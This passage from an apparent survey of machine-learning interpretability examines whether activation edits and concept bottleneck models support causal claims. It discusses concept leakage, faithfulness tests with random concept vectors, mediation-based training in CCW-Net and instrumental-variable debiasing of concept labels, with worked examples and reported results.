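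In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. The count depends on how they read common verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may not intend as causal. They describe a successful steering vector as a control handle, because someone can use it to change the model's behaviour, but this doesn't establish that the model normally uses the vector. Likewise, if activating one component produces a behaviour, other components might also be able to produce it.

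They also consider claims about single inputs, such as "without this component, the model would have refused this request", much harder to establish than claims about averages. This seems too cautious in one respect, because we can easily calculate an edit's effect on a single input by running that input with and without the edit. But we can't tell from the two runs whether the edit removed the concept and nothing else.

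*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats the reported result as an average over stated inputs and edits, and calculates confidence intervals for it. In tests on a small image model and the language model GPT-2 Small, some apparent differences between methods were not statistically supported, and the results could depend on the choice of edits.

By these standards, "BERT uses parts of speech" is too vague. A more precise claim is that removing 12 mean-difference directions for part of speech lowered BERT's word accuracy from 94.1% to 86.9% on Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' test sentences, while removing 12 random directions made almost no difference.

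## Does building a model around concepts make them causal?

When researchers edit a trained network's activations, they often can't tell whether a direction represents the concept it is named after, or whether the network normally uses that direction. A concept bottleneck model computes the class from its predicted concepts alone, which removes the doubt about whether the network uses them.

### Predicting the concepts first

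Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned ordinary networks into bottleneck models by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept. One part of the model, *g*, computes the concept scores *ĉ* = *g*(*x*) from the input *x*, and another part, *f*, computes the prediction *f*(*ĉ*). They compared three ways to train it:

- Independent training fits *f* to the true concept labels.
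- Sequential training fits *g* first, then fits *f* to the scores that *g* produces.
- Joint training fits both at once, minimising the error in the class plus λ times the error in the concepts.

One task was to grade arthritis from knee X-rays using ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs. The bottleneck models had a typical error of 0.42 to 0.44 grades, about the same as an ordinary network's 0.44. The other task was to identify birds from 200 species in the CUB dataset using 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The joint model misidentified 19.9% of the birds and the other two bottleneck models about 24%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

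In a model built around concepts, a user can correct a concept and see how the prediction changes. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten predicted signs with their recorded values, the error on the X-rays fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

Training such a model requires concept labels for the training images, which most datasets lack. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid this by starting from a finished network. They compute a CAV *v*<sub>i</sub> for each concept, using 50 pairs of images that can come from another dataset. They then replace the activations *a* of each image with the scores

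(*a* · *v*<sub>i</sub>) / ‖*v*<sub>i</sub>‖²

and train a simple linear classifier on them. Eight clinical concepts were nearly enough to detect malignant skin lesions. The classifier's AUC, a measure that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, was 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original network. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, 170 concepts were not enough, and accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0%. A hybrid version, which adds a second classifier that reads the original activations, recovered most of the loss, with 68.0%. But in the hybrid, information can reach the output without passing through any concept.

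### From the photograph to the unit

Without such a bypass, the concept units cause the output in a clear sense. If the class logit is a weighted sum of the concept scores, raising score *i* by 1 changes the logit by its weight *w*<sub>i</sub>, whatever the input. Unlike with a probe or a TCAV score, there is no need to estimate this effect or to check whether the network also stores the concept elsewhere.

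The guarantee covers only the step from the unit to the output. Koh and colleagues stress that they intervene on the model's predicted concept, not on the concept in reality. If we paint the stripes out of a photograph, the logit changes by

Σ<sub>i</sub> *w*<sub>i</sub> Δ*ĉ*<sub>i</sub>

where Δ*ĉ*<sub>i</sub> is the resulting change in the score of unit *i*. Suppose the stripes unit has a weight of 3 but has learned to respond mainly to horse-shaped bodies, because nearly all the striped things in its training data were zebras. Painting out the stripes might lower its score from 1 to only 0.9, and the logit would fall by 0.3. A user who set the unit to 0 would see the logit fall by 3. Both effects are real, but only the smaller one measures how much the prediction depends on stripes in the photograph.

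The bird labels make this problem likely. Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". The unit is trained to predict black wings even for a crow whose wings are out of view, which it can do only by using other signs that the bird is a crow.

A bottleneck can still make a model less dependent on context. In another test, Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, matching each species with one type of place, and then changed the matches between training and testing. The ordinary network got 63% of the test images wrong, while the bottleneck models got 48 to 50% wrong. Several species share each attribute, so an attribute is less closely tied to one background than a species is.

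### How a score can give away the class

A unit can also carry more than its name suggests, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a model has to recognise four equally common animals using a single concept, "striped". Its unit gives these scores:

| Animal | Striped? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra | yes | 0.9 |
| Tiger | yes | 0.7 |
| Horse | no | 0.3 |
| Lion | no | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the unit always classifies stripes correctly. Someone who knew only whether an animal was striped could identify it half the time, but the class predictor can identify it every time from the exact score. The score has 2 bits of mutual information with the animal's identity (a measure of how much one variable reveals about another), while the true stripe label has 1.

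This kind of leakage can make a correct prediction wrong. If a user confirms that the tiger is striped by setting the "striped" score to 1, the prediction changes to "zebra". *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by replacing the predicted concept values with the true ones, and takes a drop in accuracy to mean that the model was relying on leaked information. Koh and colleagues had seen a small effect like this in a joint model that gave the concepts little weight during training.

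A concept score can leak information about the class even if nobody trained it to. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to detect two concepts in handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using images that contained neither. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. The true concept labels were "no" for every image, so they could not separate odd from even, yet the second network was 69% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores depend on how much a digit resembles a 4 or a 5, and this resemblance helps identify the digit.

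Joint training makes the problem worse. In another test, the correct answer was a majority vote among three independent concepts, but the model had units for only two. The model reached an AUC of 0.999, while a network given the true labels of the same two concepts reached 0.875. The model's two units had also encoded information about the third concept.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, attribute leakage to the training objective, which rewards a unit for encoding its concept but doesn't stop it from encoding anything else. They add a penalty that pulls each unit towards one fixed value when its concept is present and another when it is absent, so that zebras and tigers would get the same score for stripes. On MPI3D, a set of images of objects with known properties, the strongest penalty removed all measurable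 leakage, but accuracy at recognising the object's shape fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. On the birds, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5%. Almudévar and colleagues don't regard the fall as a failure, because the concepts alone don't contain enough information to reach the higher figure.

### Is leakage always harmful?

A hospital may not want to give up that much accuracy. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage is necessary when the concept list is incomplete, as it usually is. For example, a model can't recognise reptiles without some information about scales, whether or not anyone has labelled them. Leakage matters less than whether users can still correct the model.

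Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training loss that measures the error in the predicted class after the true labels replace all the predicted concepts. A model trained with this loss, using 22 labelled bird attributes and 500 unlabelled units, identified 73.3% of the birds. An independently trained bottleneck with the same attributes identified 47.6%. Correcting the first model's concepts improved its accuracy further. The most important concepts were also largely the same in both models. Of the five units with the largest weights for each species, the models shared 4.3 on average.

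This is good evidence that leakage and useful corrections can coexist, but weaker evidence that the named concepts explain the predictions, because the unlabelled units account for much of the accuracy and 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial, but points out that a model without leakage would explain no more and would be less accurate. This is a strong argument for someone choosing a model to work with, but an auditor who has to rule out reliance on a patient's race still needs to know what the 500 units contain.

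### Random directions instead of concepts

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether post-hoc bottlenecks need named concepts to be accurate by replacing the concept vectors with random ones. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose with the number of random vectors, and models with named concepts were only marginally more accurate than models with the same number of random vectors. As with completeness scores, enough random vectors can give a trained classifier the information it needs.

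They therefore measured the concepts directly, using Elements, the dataset of coloured and textured shapes. The task was to sort single shapes into classes such as "red striped square". For each model, they computed the accuracy of the concept scores and the cosine similarity between the learned vectors and the true concept directions. They also replaced the trained class predictor with the correct rule for mapping concepts to classes.

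| Source of the concept examples or labels | Similarity to true direction | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained predictor | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the task itself | 0.96 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Images that look very different | 0.47 | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels, 25% random errors | 0.02 | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP | 0.05 | 56% | 99% | 54% |
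| Labels from Grounding DINO | 0.02 | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Developers use CLIP and Grounding DINO, models that match images with text, to label concepts automatically. Every trained predictor was almost perfect, including the one whose concepts were nearly useless under the correct rule. Grounding DINO often missed concepts that were present, and its 85% accuracy probably reflects how often "absent" is the right answer.

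As with filter CAVs, a low value in the similarity column doesn't prove that the concept scores are wrong. The model trained with random errors had a similarity of only 0.02, yet it detected the concepts almost perfectly.

Random errors did little harm because they are unrelated to the activations and cancel out during training. Systematic errors don't cancel. If a labelling model reports a boat whenever it sees water, the "boat" vector will partly represent water. For concept examples that come from another dataset, Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a check that needs no concept labels for the task. An analyst trains a classifier to tell the activations of the two sets of images apart and computes

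2(1 − 2ε)

where ε is the classifier's error rate. The result is 0 if it can only guess and 2 if it is always right. In their tests, this number had a correlation above 0.9 with the error that the concept detectors made on new kinds of images.

Schmalwasser and colleagues call a set of concept scores faithful if it predicts the true concept labels as well as possible on the task's own images. By this definition, a unit that predicts stripes by detecting horse-shaped bodies is perfectly faithful as long as the two always occur together. Checking for faithfulness can therefore expose wrong labels and unsuitable examples, but not confounding within the task.

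### Training the concepts to carry the effect

In CCW-Net, Rountree and colleagues build the desired causal effects into the training. They take a finished network and represent each concept by a vector. The vector's length indicates the concept's presence, and its direction can describe how the concept appears, such as how sharp a turn is. A final part, *h*, computes the output from *M*, which contains all the vectors.

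They borrow from mediation analysis, a method used in medicine and economics to divide a cause's total effect among the intermediate variables it passes through. Here the concept vectors are the intermediate variables. Let Δ<sub>j</sub> be the change in the output when all vectors start at zero and only concept *j* is switched on. Three losses then penalise departures from these conditions:

- Necessity: replacing the vector of an absent concept with one typical of its presence leaves the output unchanged.
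- Sufficiency: *h*(0) plus the Δ<sub>j</sub> of the present concepts equals the correct output.
- Independence: *h*(*M*) − *h*(0) equals the sum of all the Δ<sub>j</sub>.

The necessity loss would train the model to ignore a radiologist's correction from "no bone spur" to "bone spur". This is less of a problem when concepts exclude each other, as climbing and diving do for a plane, but most clinical signs can occur together.

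Rountree and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft that follows another and on a driving game. They compared inputs that differed in one concept and measured how much the other concepts, whose labels had not changed, moved the output. The table shows how much of this effect came from concepts that were present.

| Task | CCW-Net | CCW-Net without the causal losses | CW-Net, an earlier method |
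|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% |
| Driving | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% |

CW-Net predicted the concepts almost as accurately as CCW-Net, but its effects were spread about evenly over present and absent concepts. The confidence intervals with and without the causal losses overlapped on both tasks, so most of CCW-Net's advantage came from its architecture. But in the driving game, CCW-Net's squared error in copying the expert's actions was 28 times CW-Net's, although both could complete the track.

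On the bird photographs, Rountree and colleagues used Koh and colleagues' bottleneck model as the comparison. They set each of the 112 attributes to absent in turn and calculated its share of the total change in the output. In the standard bottleneck, 58.4% of the effect came from attributes labelled absent, even though the model predicted 97.7% of the attributes correctly. Setting an attribute to absent changes nothing if its score is already 0, so this part of the effect came from false detections and from small scores above 0, which can also carry leaked information. The 58.4% doesn't measure how often these attributes changed the predicted species, since many tiny changes can add up to a large share.

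The figure for CCW-Net was 8.7%, but neither bird model used the causal losses. CCW-Net pushes the vectors of absent concepts to zero, and a zero vector contributes nothing. The result therefore supports the architecture but does not test the losses.

The method assumes that the concept list includes the key factors behind the output. If a factor is missing, information about it can reach the output only through the vectors of other concepts, and a vector with 16 numbers can hold far more of it than a single score can. In tests that removed one of the four aircraft concepts, the share carried by present concepts fell from 97% to between 80% and 95%. But a high share doesn't show whether the "climb" vector also contains other information. Wrong labels reduced the share more, to 72% when 10% of the labels were wrong, while concept accuracy barely changed.

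### Using the class to clean the concept labels

Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, address errors that arise earlier, in the annotations. In one photograph of a pelagic cormorant, reflections made the bird look green, and the annotator recorded a green back with full certainty. The lighting affected both the image and the concept label, so a model trained on such labels could learn to detect green light.

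Their solution comes from economics, where researchers use instrumental variables to remove confounding. An instrument is a variable that is related to the supposed cause but not to the confounder. Bahadori and Heckerman use the class label, here the species. They write the annotation *c* as

*c* = *f*<sub>1</sub>(*y*) + *h*(*u*) + noise

where *y* is the species, *u* is the confounder, and *f*<sub>1</sub> and *h* are unknown functions. If *u* is independent of *y*, averaging over all photographs of a species leaves *f*<sub>1</sub>(*y*) plus a constant that is the same for every species. They therefore replace each annotation with its species average, train a network to predict these averages from the images, and predict the species from the results. For the cormorant's green back, the species average was 0.12 and the new model predicted 0.11. The share of birds whose correct species was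 among the model's top five guesses rose from 39.5% to 49.3%. The same averages can replace the concept labels in TCAV.

This method works only if the confounder is independent of the class. Suppose green light adds 1 to the annotation for a green back. If it affects 30% of the photographs of every species, every species' average rises by 0.3 and the differences between species stay correct. If it affects 60% of the cormorant photographs, because cormorants live by the water, but only 10% of the crow photographs, the averages differ by 0.5 although neither bird is green. In Goyal and colleagues' examples, the confounding concept is correlated with the class, so this method would not remove it.

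Averaging also discards real differences between birds of the same species. The new targets depend only on the species, so a network can predict them by identifying the species and outputting its average, without using the appearance of the bird's back. The higher accuracy could therefore come from cleaner concepts or from units that encode the species more directly. Repainting the back in a few photographs and checking whether the unit's score changes to match would help distinguish these explanations.
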